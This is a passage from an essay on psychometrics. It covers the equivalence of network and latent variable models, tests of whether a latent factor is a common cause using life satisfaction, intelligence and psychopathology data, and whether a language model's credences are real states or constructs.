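The sum over pairs is therefore (s² − n)/2. Since n is the same for every pattern, it can go into the constant in front, now written Z′, and the Ising model becomes

P(x) = (1/Z′) exp(Σ τᵢxᵢ) exp(cs²/2)

All the influence of the answers on one another is in exp(cs²/2). The mathematician Mark Kac, who was studying magnets in the 1960s, realized that one can replace an expression like this with an average over a new variable. If θ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance c, then for any number s

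E[exp(θs)] = exp(cs²/2)

The density of θ is proportional to exp(−θ²/2c). Multiplying it by exp(θs) gives an exponent of θs − θ²/2c, which equals cs²/2 − (θ − cs)²/2c. The second term gives the same normal curve, centered at cs instead of 0. Its area is unchanged, so the average of exp(θs) is exp(cs²/2).

Now substitute the average into the Ising model. Because θs is the sum of the terms θxᵢ, the result is

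P(x) = (1/Z′) ∫ f(θ) Π exp(xᵢ(θ + τᵢ)) dθ

where f is the normal density and Π means multiplying over all the answers. The square has gone, and with it every product of two answers. For a given θ, each answer has a separate factor.

These factors are not yet probabilities. Let Dᵢ(θ) be the sum of the factor for "yes" and the factor for "no", which is exp(θ + τᵢ) + exp(−θ − τᵢ). Dividing each factor by Dᵢ(θ) turns it into a probability, and multiplying f(θ) by the same quantities leaves the total unchanged:

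P(x) = ∫ g(θ) Π [exp(xᵢ(θ + τᵢ)) / Dᵢ(θ)] dθ, where g(θ) = f(θ) Π Dᵢ(θ) / Z′

The expression in square brackets is the probability of answer i given θ. The log-odds of "yes" are 2(θ + τᵢ), so this is a Rasch model in which a person's ability is 2θ and an item's difficulty is −2τᵢ. The answers are independent given θ, and g(θ) describes how θ varies across people. Every step is exact. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) gives essentially this proof. Physicists had long used Kac's method without realizing that it produced the probabilities of the Rasch model.

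### Three answers under both readings

Suppose there are three questions, no thresholds, and c = 0.5. There are eight possible patterns of answers. In two of them all the answers agree, and in the other six one answer differs from the rest.

| Pattern | Number of patterns | Network weight, exp(0.5 Σ xᵢxⱼ) | Latent-variable weight, E[exp(θs)] | Probability of each pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 2 | exp(1.5) = 4.48 | exp(2.25) = 9.49 | 0.356 |
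| One differs | 6 | exp(−0.5) = 0.61 | exp(0.25) = 1.28 | 0.048 |

The two columns of weights differ only by a constant factor of 2.12, which cancels when each column is divided by its total. Under either reading, all three answers agree with probability 2 × 0.356, or 0.71, compared with 0.25 if the answers were unrelated.

A network theorist explains the 0.71 probability of three matching answers by saying that each answer pulls the others towards it. A common-cause theorist explains it by saying that people differ in θ. Someone with θ = 1.5 says "yes" to each question with probability 0.95, so they give three matching answers with probability 0.86. For someone with θ = 0, the probability of three matching answers is 0.25. Averaging over the distribution g again gives 0.71.

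### Selection as a third explanation

Kruis and Maris add an explanation in which the answers have no common cause and do not influence one another. Suppose that people answer the three questions as if by tossing fair coins, and that a researcher's data include everyone whose answers all agree but only 13.5 per cent of the others. Of every 1,000 people, the data include all 250 with matching answers and about 101 of the remaining 750. The share of people in the data with matching answers is therefore 250 out of 351, or 0.71.

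In general, a person's chance of getting into the data has to be proportional to exp(cs²/2), so people with extreme totals in either direction are the most likely to appear. Kruis and Maris call this a common-effect model because the answers jointly cause an effect, such as selection, and the researcher looks only at cases where the effect is present. A study that recruited severely depressed patients and healthy volunteers, but few people in between, would select in roughly this way.

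Many forms of selection do not produce positive correlations. Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2017) point out in *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* that if each symptom simply adds to the chance of a diagnosis, the symptoms will be negatively correlated among diagnosed patients. A patient who lacks one symptom must have received the diagnosis because of others. The common-effect model is therefore not a plausible explanation of every set of positive correlations, although it fits the same data as the network and latent variable models.

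The choice of explanation affects how researchers interpret a puzzling result. Kruis and Maris imagine a personality questionnaire on which managers agree with certain items more often than other people with the same trait score. On a common-cause reading, the items are biased. On a network reading, the network may be missing a variable. On a common-effect reading, the result is to be expected, because the items measure the characteristics that get people selected as managers.

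Kruis and Maris argue that the three models are one model with three interpretations, and that this equivalence may explain why implausible latent variable models have been so successful. But some networks may also fit well because an unobserved common cause produced the links, as Epskamp and colleagues acknowledge. Because the models are equivalent, the proof does not favor either the network or the common cause explanation.

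### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers the probabilities of the answer patterns for one fixed set of questions, not what would happen if somebody intervened. Suppose that the three answers report insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration, with every pair coupled at c = 0.5. Half of all people have fatigue, but only 19 per cent of those without insomnia do. These figures are the same under both readings. Suppose that a treatment then removes everyone's insomnia and does nothing else. The share of people with fatigue falls from 50 to 19 per cent if the network is real, but stays at 50 if the symptoms have a common cause.

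For this reason Marsman and colleagues distinguish a statistical model, which gives the probabilities of the data, from a conceptual model, which describes how the data arise. The Ising equation is a causal model of magnets only because physicists also have a theory of magnetism. In psychology, experiments on single symptoms would have to support the causal reading. Even these experiments do not always show whether symptoms cause one another or share a common cause. If insomnia can make the underlying depression worse, then curing it relieves fatigue on the common-cause account too. A treatment might also act directly on both depression and sleep. And the data from an experiment, taken by themselves, can again be described by both a network model and a latent variable model.

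A network theorist makes a realist claim too. Epskamp and colleagues describe the latent variable as a convenient fiction when a network has produced the data, but they add that the links must then be actual interactions, not just correlations. Someone who regards both the latent variable and the links as ways to summarize answers has no reason beyond convenience to prefer either description. When researchers put each wording of a question to a language model in a fresh conversation, no answer can influence another, so any links would have to lie in what the model has learned.

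Psychologists who fit a Rasch model usually assume that θ is normally distributed across people, but in the proof its distribution g is a mixture of n + 1 normal curves, one for each possible total score. With no thresholds, g has one peak if c is at most 1/n and two if c is larger. For three answers and c = 0.5, the peaks are at about −1.29 and 1.29, where the probability of "yes" is 0.07 and 0.93.

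Marsman and colleagues simulated 10,000 people who answered 20 questions according to a network. With couplings below about 0.054, a Rasch model with a normally distributed latent variable fitted the data well. By 0.066, a statistical test rejected the normal distribution. A mixture of two normal distributions fitted better when the couplings were strong. A network and the usual Rasch model can therefore give different predictions, but a psychologist who finds a poor fit can keep the common cause and change its distribution.

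The two readings also differ over what happens when variables are added. Suppose we add a fourth symptom to the network, coupled to each of the others at 0.5. The probability that the first three agree rises from 0.71 to 0.84. With ten symptoms coupled in the same way, all ten would agree 99.9 per cent of the time. In a common-cause model with a fixed distribution of θ, adding a fourth indicator doesn't change the joint distribution of the first three. It also allows a psychologist to estimate θ more precisely, whereas in the latent variable version of the network the variance of θ given the answers stays at c, however many answers there are.

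This difference is hard to use as a test, because adding a question to a questionnaire does not add a symptom to the patient. If a network has four symptoms and the psychiatrist asks about only three, the patients' answers look like those from a three-symptom network with a coupling of 0.68. An estimated coupling may therefore partly reflect variables that nobody measured.

### Unequal links and other kinds of data

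Real couplings are unlikely to be equal, but the method still works if one breaks the table of couplings into several squared sums and applies Kac's identity to each. The result is a model with several latent variables instead of one, and each answer has its own loading on each variable. Psychometricians call this multidimensional item response theory.

Epskamp and colleagues' chain of three symptoms can be rewritten as a model with two latent variables. On the first, insomnia and poor concentration each have a loading of 0.84, and fatigue has a loading of 1.19. On the second, the loadings are 0.84 for insomnia, −0.84 for poor concentration and zero for fatigue. The two variables' contributions to the association between insomnia and poor concentration cancel, so the model reproduces the missing link between these symptoms. A psychologist who found these loadings might look for two traits,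 even though the data came from a chain.

The breakdown is not unique, either. A symptom's coupling with itself doesn't affect the probabilities, so it can take any value within the limits that keep the identity applicable. Marsman and colleagues show that different values give very different loadings but exactly the same probabilities for the answers. For these models, the data alone don't determine what the latent variables are.

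Still, one description can be simpler than the other. It may take many latent variables to reproduce a network with few links, and a network must link every pair of observed variables to reproduce a single latent variable. Epskamp and colleagues simulated 500 people answering ten questions, once with two correlated factors and once with a sparse network. The network that best predicted the first data set had two clusters and two dominant dimensions, while the best network for the second had few links and no dominant dimension. The standard methods for estimating networks from small samples assume that most links are missing, so they are a poor choice when the variables share a common cause.

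Similar results hold for continuous scores, where a network link is the correlation between two tests with all the other tests held fixed. The one-factor model of four intelligence tests, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, implies links between all six pairs, from 0.40 for the first two tests down to 0.10 for the last two. A network with all six links can reproduce any six correlations. The factor model has only four loadings, so it cannot fit every set of correlations. A good fit is therefore more informative for the factor model than for the full network, although a network with some links left out can also fail to fit.

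Psychometricians have since extended the connection to rating scales with more than two options and found close parallels between network and latent variable models for measurements repeated over time. They have also found that one network can describe a whole population even if its members have different networks. For example, two answers with no thresholds and a coupling of 0.5 agree 73 per cent of the time. Marsman and Huth showed in 2023 how such a coupling can arise from people who differ. The answers could always agree in 46 per cent of people and be unrelated in the rest, in which case the coupling of 0.5 describes the population but neither group. Network theorists therefore face the same problem as realists about intelligence, that a model of a population may not describe the individuals in it.

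### Coins, patterns and types

A latent variable model can fit well even when there is nothing to measure. In 1978 Wood showed that coin tosses satisfy the Rasch model. Suppose a thousand people each toss ten coins, and a psychologist scores heads as a correct answer. Some people get eight heads and others get two. The Rasch model holds exactly, with everyone having the same ability and every coin having a difficulty equal to that ability. If the coins are biased, the model still holds, but with different difficulties.

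The model correctly implies that people do not differ, so its good fit is not evidence that the test measures a skill. A psychologist can avoid this mistake by checking the variance of θ, which is zero here. In the network version, the coupling is also zero.

Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proved more generally in 1981 that for any set of yes-or-no answers with a joint probability distribution, some variable makes the answers independent when it is held fixed. The variable can have one value for each possible pattern of answers. For the three symptoms in the chain, it has eight values, with the probabilities that Epskamp and colleagues calculated, such as 0.35 for no symptoms and 0.19 for all three. Holding the variable fixed makes every answer certain, and answers that are certain are trivially independent.

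This "latent variable" only repeats the data. Local independence alone therefore rules out nothing, and a common-cause model is testable only because of its further restrictions. In the Rasch model, people differ along a single dimension, and the probability of "yes" rises with θ for every item. It follows that no two answers can be negatively correlated, which data could contradict. A network with a negative coupling c between every pair of answers has no equivalent Rasch model, because c would have to be the variance of θ, and a variance cannot be negative.

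The form of the latent variable is also uncertain. People may differ by degrees, or they may fall into a few distinct types, each with its own average score on every test. In a latent profile model, people belong to such types, and scores are uncorrelated within each type. A latent profile model with p types implies the same covariances as a model with p − 1 continuous factors.

Suppose that a population is split evenly between two types of people, and that the average scores on four intelligence tests are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for one type and the negatives of these for the other. Within each type, the scores are unrelated. Across the whole population, the covariance between the first two tests is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and between the last two it is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, exactly as in the one-factor model. More generally, the averages of two types lie on a line, those of three types in a plane,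 and those of p types in a space of at most p − 1 dimensions.

The models match only in their covariances. Two types of people who are far enough apart produce two peaks in the total scores, while a normally distributed factor with normal errors produces one, so the full distribution of scores can distinguish these models. But a network of yes-or-no symptoms with strong couplings also produces two peaks, because most people end up with nearly all the symptoms or nearly none, so two peaks would not show that there are two types of people.

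## Tests of the common-cause reading on human data

When a common-cause model and a network model fit the same answers equally well, researchers have to look for predictions on which the models differ. Some studies check whether an outside variable, such as later death, is related to every indicator in the proportions that a common cause requires. Others compare a common-cause model with networks that lack some of the possible links, and a few follow people's abilities or symptoms over several years.

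### When everything runs through the latent variable

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, distinguish two claims that psychologists often conflate. The basic factor model, Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, concerns only the indicators. The structural interpretation adds that the indicators have no effects of their own, and that whatever affects them does so through the latent factor η. Psychologists commonly find that one factor fits a questionnaire, add up the answers, and study the causes and effects of the total. This assumes the structural interpretation, which the good fit does not support. One factor could fit perfectly even if only one of the items affected people's health.

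The structural interpretation has a consequence that researchers can check without observing η. Let Z be any outside variable, such as whether a person received a treatment. If everything runs through η, then once we know someone's η, knowing Z tells us nothing more about their answers. The average answer to item i in the group with Z = z is therefore

E(Xᵢ | Z = z) = λᵢ E(η | Z = z)

The error term has dropped out because it averages zero whatever the value of η. Subtracting the same equation for another group, with Z = z*, gives

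E(Xᵢ | Z = z) − E(Xᵢ | Z = z*) = λᵢ [E(η | Z = z) − E(η | Z = z*)]

The expression in square brackets is the difference between the groups in the latent variable, which is the same for every item. So dividing the groups' difference on each item by that item's loading must give the same number every time.

If a training program raises intelligence by half a standard deviation, average scores on the four intelligence tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 should rise by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25. If such a program raises only the vocabulary score, by 0.40, the structural interpretation is false, however well the four loadings reproduce the correlations among the tests.

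The theorem also applies when Z comes after the answers, or when Z and η merely share a cause. For example, smoking might make people both less satisfied and more likely to die. The researcher does not have to adjust for smoking. Under the structural interpretation, smoking can affect the answers only through η, so the association it creates must also follow the loadings.

An outside variable such as a gene can therefore help test whether intelligence is a common cause of abilities. In the mutualism simulation with 16 abilities and equal support between them, all the abilities have the same loading, so the structural interpretation requires a gene to raise them all equally. But a gene that affects only the resources for memory would raise memory six times as much as any other ability. The test scores alone fit both theories, but the gene's unequal effects would contradict the structural interpretation.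 Passing the test is weaker evidence for a common cause than failing is against it, because a gene that affected the resources for all 16 abilities equally would pass even if mutualism were true.

### Life satisfaction and mortality

The Satisfaction with Life Scale has five statements, which people rate from 1 to 7, and psychologists add the ratings to get a total between 5 and 35. A single factor accounts for much of the variation in the answers. In 2020 Kim and colleagues used the scale with 12,998 participants in the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey. They found that people in the top third on the total had 0.74 times the bottom third's risk of dying within four years, after adjusting for many variables, including income, illness and personality. They also analyzed each statement separately.

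| Statement | Risk ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| In most ways my life is close to my ideal | 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.91 |
| The conditions of my life are excellent | 0.79 | 0.66 to 0.95 |
| I am satisfied with my life | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.84 |
| So far I have gotten the important things I want in life | 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.99 |
| If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing | 0.98 | 0.83 to 1.16 |

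The last statement, about regret, has almost no association with mortality. That alone doesn't refute the structural interpretation, because an item with a low loading should have a weaker association with everything. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore used 12,135 people with complete records to test whether the differences between people who died and people who survived were proportional to the loadings. If the structural interpretation were true, their test statistic, which has 4 degrees of freedom, would average 4 and exceed 9.5 only one time in twenty. It was 57.25, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about once in 90 billion times.

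This test depends on estimates of the loadings, which can be wrong if the items' errors are correlated. A second test doesn't need these estimates, because it uses an outside variable with at least three values. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt divided 10,362 people into four groups, according to whether they had exercised at least once a week before the study began and whether they had died. Each item then has three differences, one between the first group and each of the others. Under the structural interpretation, these differences can be larger for some items than for others, but their proportions must be the same for every item. If the third group differs from the first by twice as much as the second group does on one item, it must do so on every item. The test statistic was 141.73, but its average would be 8 if the structural interpretation were true.

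The second result is harder to interpret because the groups differ in exercise as well as survival. People who exercise may rate the conditions of their life more highly for reasons unrelated to their general satisfaction, which alone could produce a violation. In that case, the structural interpretation would still be false, but not because of mortality.

Both tests also assume that the expected answer to each item rises in a straight line with η, but answers on a seven-point scale can't rise past 7. If most satisfied people already give one statement a 7, a further rise in satisfaction will move that item less than others, and the differences will not be proportional even if life satisfaction is the only cause. And with more than 10,000 people, even a small departure from proportionality can produce a tiny p-value. The risk ratios are a better guide to the size of the problem, and they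 suggest that it lies mainly with the regret item.

### What the rejection shows

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt conclude that the scale does not measure a single life satisfaction responsible for all the causal effects. It doesn't follow that the answers themselves affect how long people live. Suppose that people come to accept their past choices as they get older, whether or not they become more satisfied in general. Age would then raise agreement with the regret statement directly. Because age also raises the risk of death, it could cancel the association between low agreement and dying. In this case no answer affects mortality, but age affects an item without going through η, which the structural interpretation rules out. The same problem arises when managers endorse a personality item more often than other people with the same trait score.

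It also doesn't follow that life satisfaction is unreal. A realist can hold that satisfaction causes all five answers and that something else, such as a habit of dwelling on the past, also influences one of them. The realist would then have to stop using the total as a stand-in for satisfaction in causal studies. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt don't recommend dropping the scale, because an average of five judgments about one's life may be worth knowing in its own right. They recommend analyzing items one at a time, which reviewers often criticize, until there is evidence for the structural interpretation.

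Removing the regret item might make the other four items relate to mortality in the same way, but they could still differ in how they relate to income or illness, or in how they respond to therapy. Evidence for a structural latent variable would have to come from tests on many outcomes and many treatments, none of which led to rejection. A scale that passed all of these tests could still fail later. If a new therapy directly improved two of the five answers and became common, those two answers would become more strongly correlated, and a one-factor model might no longer fit.

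### Ordinary and partial correlations

Some tests need only the indicators. A network with all its links can reproduce any correlations, so the informative comparison is between a single factor and a network with missing links. In *Latent Variable Models and Networks*, Van Bork, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2021) identify three differences between these two models. All three concern the partial correlation between two variables, which is their correlation with the remaining variables held fixed.

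A one-factor model implies that the partial correlation between two indicators, holding the others fixed, has the same sign as their ordinary correlation and is weaker, but is never exactly zero. This is because the other indicators measure the latent variable η imperfectly, so holding them fixed partly fixes η and removes only some of the association. In a network with missing links, some partial correlations are zero, and others can be stronger than the ordinary correlation or have the opposite sign.

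With three tests this takes only a line of algebra. The partial correlation between tests 1 and 2, holding test 3 fixed, is

(r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)]

Under the one-factor model each correlation is a product of two loadings, so the numerator equals λ₁λ₂(1 − λ₃²). It has the same sign as λ₁λ₂, the ordinary correlation, and is zero only if test 3 measures η perfectly. Both factors under the square root are at least 1 − λ₃², so the partial correlation can't be stronger than λ₁λ₂. *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) notes that Holland and Rosenbaum proved in 1986 that a single common cause leaves a link between every pair of indicators in the general case too.

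Suppose instead that insomnia and loss of appetite each cause fatigue but are nearly unrelated. Fatigue correlates at 0.6 with each of them, and they correlate at 0.1 with each other. With appetite held fixed, the correlation between insomnia and fatigue rises to 0.68, because appetite no longer adds variation in fatigue that insomnia can't explain. No single factor could produce these correlations, because fatigue would need a loading of about 1.9, and the factor would then explain more than 100% of the variance in fatigue.

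Because of sampling error, a true partial correlation of zero can come out as 0.02 or −0.03 in a sample, and a weak positive one can come out negative. Van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp, in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*, deal with this by resampling the participants with replacement 1,000 times and recalculating the partial and ordinary correlations each time. Their test rejects the one-factor model if a partial correlation is reliably stronger than the ordinary one or reliably of the opposite sign. The 2021 article proposes comparing how probable the data are under each of the two models.

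These tests can reject a single factor, but a theory with several factors may survive. Kan, van der Maas and Levine analyzed seven memory and attention tests taken by 903 people aged 65 or over. Delayed word recall correlated at 0.11 with a test of switching attention, but at −0.09 with the other five tests held fixed. This reversal counts against one common cause for all seven tests. But psychologists already had a two-factor model for this battery, with one factor for memory and another for the remaining tests, and nobody would expect immediate and delayed recall of the same words to be related only through general ability.

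*Latent Variable Models and Networks* also argues that equivalent models can differ in plausibility, since a restriction that makes sense in one framework can be an odd coincidence in the other. In the chain of three symptoms, a network theorist can say that insomnia and poor concentration have no link because neither affects the other, but a common-cause theorist has no reason to expect the effects of two latent variables to cancel exactly. Conversely, mutualism would need a special pattern of support to produce the links that a single factor implies.

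### Networks against *g*

Kan, van der Maas and Levine (2019), in *Extending psychometric network analysis*, compared a *g* model with a network model using the scores of 1,800 people aged 16 to 89 on the fifteen subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. In the *g* model, the subtests load on four factors (verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed), and *g* explains why the four factors correlate. For the network, they calculated the partial correlations between all 105 pairs of subtests and used a search procedure to remove links that were probably zero, which left 49.

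Kan and colleagues then did the same with two other data sets. The first came from 301 schoolchildren who took nine tests in the 1930s. The researchers split the children at random into two halves, found a network in one half, and fitted it to the other. The second came from 3,779 American adults who took seven short tests by telephone. The researchers found the network in people aged 35 to 54 and fitted it to two older groups. The rival model for the telephone tests had two correlated factors without a *g* above them, because two factors are too few to test one.

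The table gives two measures of fit for each comparison. A lower root mean square error of approximation means a better fit. Values of 0.08 or less usually count as acceptable, and 0.05 or less as good. A higher comparative fit index means a better fit.

| Data | Error, factor model | Error, network | Fit index, factor model | Fit index, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wechsler subtests, 1,800 people | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
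| School tests, second half of the children | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Telephone tests, 903 people aged 65 or over | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The network fitted better in all three comparisons. The first result is the least convincing, because Kan and colleagues chose the network's links using the same data they used to measure its fit. The network also had 64 adjustable numbers to the *g* model's 34. It still scored much better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model for each adjustable number (610 against 1,177, where lower is better). The scores were closer on the schoolchildren's data. In the half where Kan and colleagues found the network, the *g* model scored slightly better, with 3,912 against 3,913. In the other half the network scored better, with 3,817 against 3,835.

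To check whether the network was preferred only because it was more flexible, Kan and colleagues simulated scores for 1,800 people 1,000 times. When the *g* model had generated the scores, and so was exactly right, the Bayesian criterion favoured it 99.8 per cent of the time and never favoured the network.

Psychologists don't think the *g* model is exactly right. Two subtests that both involve scanning symbols against the clock may share a little that their common factor misses. The *g* model makes no allowance for this, while the network can keep a link between the two subtests. Most defenders of *g* would hold a version of the theory with a few such extra associations, but Kan and colleagues did not simulate one. When they generated scores from the observed correlations, without assuming either model, the Bayesian criterion chose the network every time. That shows that the network describes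 the correlations more closely, but a *g* theory that is nearly true could lose in the same way.

Kan and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that their results argue clearly against *g* and in favor of mutualism. A link in their network is a partial correlation between adults' scores on one occasion, whereas mutualism is a claim about how abilities help one another grow. They acknowledge that they had no data on how individuals change, and that common influences such as genes or education may exist. They found that the same set of links fitted all three age groups for the telephone tests, but that the strength of the links differed between the groups.

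A general factor isn't strong evidence for *g* either. Van Bork, Epskamp and colleagues (2017), in *What is the p-factor of psychopathology?*, point out that if all the tests correlate positively with each other, factor analysis will always produce a general factor at some level, whatever caused the correlations. They also warn against relying on fit when two models are nearly equivalent. In simulations by other researchers, fit statistics often favored a model in which *g* acts directly on every test, even when the scores came from a model in which *g* acts through group factors.

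### McFarland's objection

Dennis McFarland objected that comparisons like Kan and colleagues' were unfair. Network researchers work with partial correlations and set many of them to zero, so their models have much less association to account for than factor models do. When McFarland fitted both kinds of model to both kinds of correlation, the networks did better on the partial correlations and the factor models did better on the ordinary ones.

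Kan and several co-authors replied in *How to Compare Psychometric Factor and Network Models* (2020), which they wrote with McFarland's encouragement and published after his death. They argue that the standard software McFarland used is unsuitable for the comparison. A network's links imply a full set of ordinary correlations, just as a factor model's loadings do. For instance, if tests 1 and 2 have a link of 0.5, tests 2 and 3 also have a link of 0.5, and tests 1 and 3 have no link, the ordinary correlations must be 0.58, 0.58 and 0.33 respectively. The fair procedure is to calculate the correlations that each model implies and compare both sets with the same observed correlations.

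This reply answers the objection, and the 2019 study had already compared the models in this way. The co-authors also criticized a five-factor model of intelligence that McFarland had proposed, because different parameter values fit equally well, so the data can't determine them. Their reanalysis of the Wechsler scores with software designed for the purpose again favored a network. They also found that networks of intelligence replicate from one standardization sample to another, so the links are unlikely to be accidents of one sample. Replication doesn't show whether the links are causal, since correlations that come from a common cause replicate as well.

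### Following people over time

Mutualism is a theory of development, so its most distinctive predictions concern age. If abilities start out unrelated and become correlated by supporting one another, the general factor should be weak in young children and grow stronger as they get older. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, tested this in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90 by measuring the share of variance in total scores that the general factor accounts for. This share rose only slightly between ages 2.5 and about 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests each age group took.

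Gignac stressed the study's limitations but concluded that it failed to confirm mutualism. The result counts against a version of the theory in which abilities support one another mostly during the school years. It is weaker evidence against a version in which abilities have already influenced one another a great deal by age 2.5, because the theory doesn't specify how fast growth happens.

Other researchers measure the same people more than once to see whether skill in one area predicts improvement in another. Kan and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Rogier Kievit and others followed adolescents and young adults. Participants with larger vocabularies at the start improved more in reasoning with abstract patterns, and better initial reasoning likewise predicted larger gains in vocabulary. A model in which the two abilities influenced each other fitted better than one in which a general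 factor drove development. This is better evidence for mutualism than a network fitted to data from one occasion, because it concerns change. But a shared cause such as good schooling could also produce this pattern by improving both abilities in the same people.

A larger study of younger children found a different pattern. Fiedler, Barton and Kipman (2025), in *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement*, tested 1,726 primary school pupils once a year for four years. Reasoning ability predicted later mathematics achievement more strongly than mathematics achievement predicted later reasoning, although the second effect grew slightly over time. The study is only a partial test of mutualism, since achievement in a school subject depends on teaching as well as ability. In this type of model, stable differences between children can also appear as effects of one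 ability on another.

The most direct comparison of the two theories concerns mental disorders. Psychiatric symptoms of all kinds tend to occur together, and some psychologists attribute this to a general liability called the p factor, by analogy with *g*. In *Common Cause Versus Dynamic Mutualism*, Aristodemou, Kievit and colleagues (2023) turned each theory into a model of change and registered their analysis plan in advance. They used questionnaires that 1,482 young people in Zurich answered at about ages 13, 15, 17 and 20. The questions covered anxiety and depression, aggression, attention problems and a lack of helpfulness towards others.

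In the common-cause model, only the p factor changes by its own dynamics, and the four domains follow it. In the mutualism model, the change in each domain depends on its own previous level and on the previous levels of the other three:

change in domain A = φ × (previous level of A) + γ × (previous level of B) + …

Each φ is the effect of a domain on itself, and each γ is the effect of one domain on another. If mutualism is right, most of the γ's should be positive, because problems in one domain should worsen problems in the others.

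The mutualism model fitted better on every measure the researchers had chosen in advance, but its γ's gave little evidence that the domains reinforce one another, as the theory claims. Of the 36 estimates, 21 were positive and 15 were negative. Only five were statistically significant, and two of those were negative. The mutualism model may have fitted better partly because it also let changes in different domains correlate for unmeasured reasons, whereas the common-cause model did not.

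The same researchers analyzed depression in 6,443 European adults, averaging about 61 years old, over five rounds of interviews. They grouped twelve symptoms into two sets, one for emotional distress and one for loss of motivation. The common-cause model fit better on one index and the mutualism model fit better on another. Most couplings between the two sets were again close to zero. The mutualism model fit much worse when the unexplained changes in the two sets were forced to be uncorrelated, which suggests that something outside the model, such as bereavement or illness, was affecting both.

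A defender of mutualism can reply that the interviews were too far apart. A bad night makes people tired the next day, and a questionnaire two years later will not detect this. Aristodemou and colleagues accept that this could explain their results, but they think it also shows how much freedom defenders of the theory have, since it doesn't specify how quickly one symptom should affect another. They suggest that a general vulnerability may make it easier for one symptom to set off another, and that symptoms such as lost sleep may in turn increase the vulnerability. The symptoms would then have a common cause and also form a network.

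## What a realist about a language model's credence must claim

Psychologists argue about intelligence and life satisfaction mostly from people's answers, because they can't find either one in a brain. Researchers who study a language model can also inspect its weights, the numbers fixed during training, and its activations, the numbers it computes each time it runs. So if a realist claims that the model has a credence about two lakes, and that this credence produces its answers, researchers can check that claim in some detail.

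The meaning of the realist's claim depends on what a credence is. Philosophers and economists disagreed about what a person's credence is long before anyone asked about a language model's.

### Causes and constructs

Franz goes out to buy a cappuccino. He wants coffee, and he believes that Starbucks has some and that his office doesn't. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use this example to explain two views of beliefs and desires. A mentalist holds that Franz's beliefs and desire are real states that caused him to go out. A behaviorist holds that they are constructs that redescribe what he did.

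Behaviorists about credence rely on a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. If a person's preferences among actions are consistent in certain ways, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, assuming the person always chooses the action with the highest expected utility (the value of each outcome times its probability, summed over the outcomes). Suppose a language model is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika and a lottery ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.75. A behaviorist assigns the model a credence of 0.75 that Baikal is deeper, and means only that the model makes choices like this one.

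The same choices fit other numbers if the rule for valuing a bet also changes. For example, one can multiply every credence by 9 and add 1, so that 0.75 becomes 7.75, and then value a bet by multiplying its payoff by the new number and subtracting the payoff. If every dollar is worth the same, the $100 bet has a value of 775 − 100 = 675, nine times the old value of 75. The value of every other bet also rises ninefold, so the model makes the same choices. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, concludes that being representable as having certain degrees of belief is not the same as having them.

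*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that a realist can accept these numbers as another way of writing the same credences, just as we could measure length on an odd scale and rewrite the laws of physics to suit. But some numbers that fit the choices describe a different state of mind. The language model might have a credence of only 0.56 and like risk so much that it treats every chance as if it were its square root, here 0.75. Or it might have a credence of 0.5 and value money 1.5 times as much if Baikal is deeper and half as much if it isn't, which again makes the bet worth 75. A behaviorist sees no difference between either case and a credence of 0.75, because the choices are the same. A realist sees three different states, and the model is 75 per cent confident about the lakes in only one of them.

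Dietrich and List think the realist is right about people. They borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest takes the medium apple when the host offers a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is gone. The guest might be following a rule of politeness or trying to win the host's approval. The choices fit both explanations, but asking the guest, or watching what they do elsewhere, could show that one is wrong. Their main argument is that scientists accept electrons because their best theories of matter require them. The best theories of choice require beliefs and preferences, so economists should accept these too, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.

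This argument is weaker for language models, because no established theory of their behavior requires credences. Researchers can also calculate a model's answers from its weights without mentioning beliefs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, replies to this kind of objection that such a calculation is hard for people to follow, doesn't give the reasons for an action, and misses generalizations. His reply gives researchers a good reason to look for credences in a language model, but not yet a reason to think it has them.

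Behaviorism still has defenders. Thoma's *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* (2021) defends a behavioral reading even for people who want to explain choices by what someone believes and wants. Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2016) argues that theories of how agents should choose need the behaviorist reading, but that mentalism is preferable for describing how agents do choose. Researchers who question a language model are usually describing it, so Okasha's preference for mentalism would usually apply to their work.

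### Roles and patterns

David Lewis asked how one could work out what a man named Karl believes and wants from the physical facts about him. Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis took beliefs and desires to be inner states, probably patterns of connections between neurons, that count as beliefs and desires because of their causal role, meaning what typically causes them and what they typically cause. Readers often take Lewis to mean instead that Karl's beliefs are whatever would make his behavior most rational, which Elliott thinks is a mistake. We label these inner states with propositions and probabilities in the way that we label temperatures with numbers, so Karl's brain needn't contain the number 0.75 for Karl to have a credence of 0.75.

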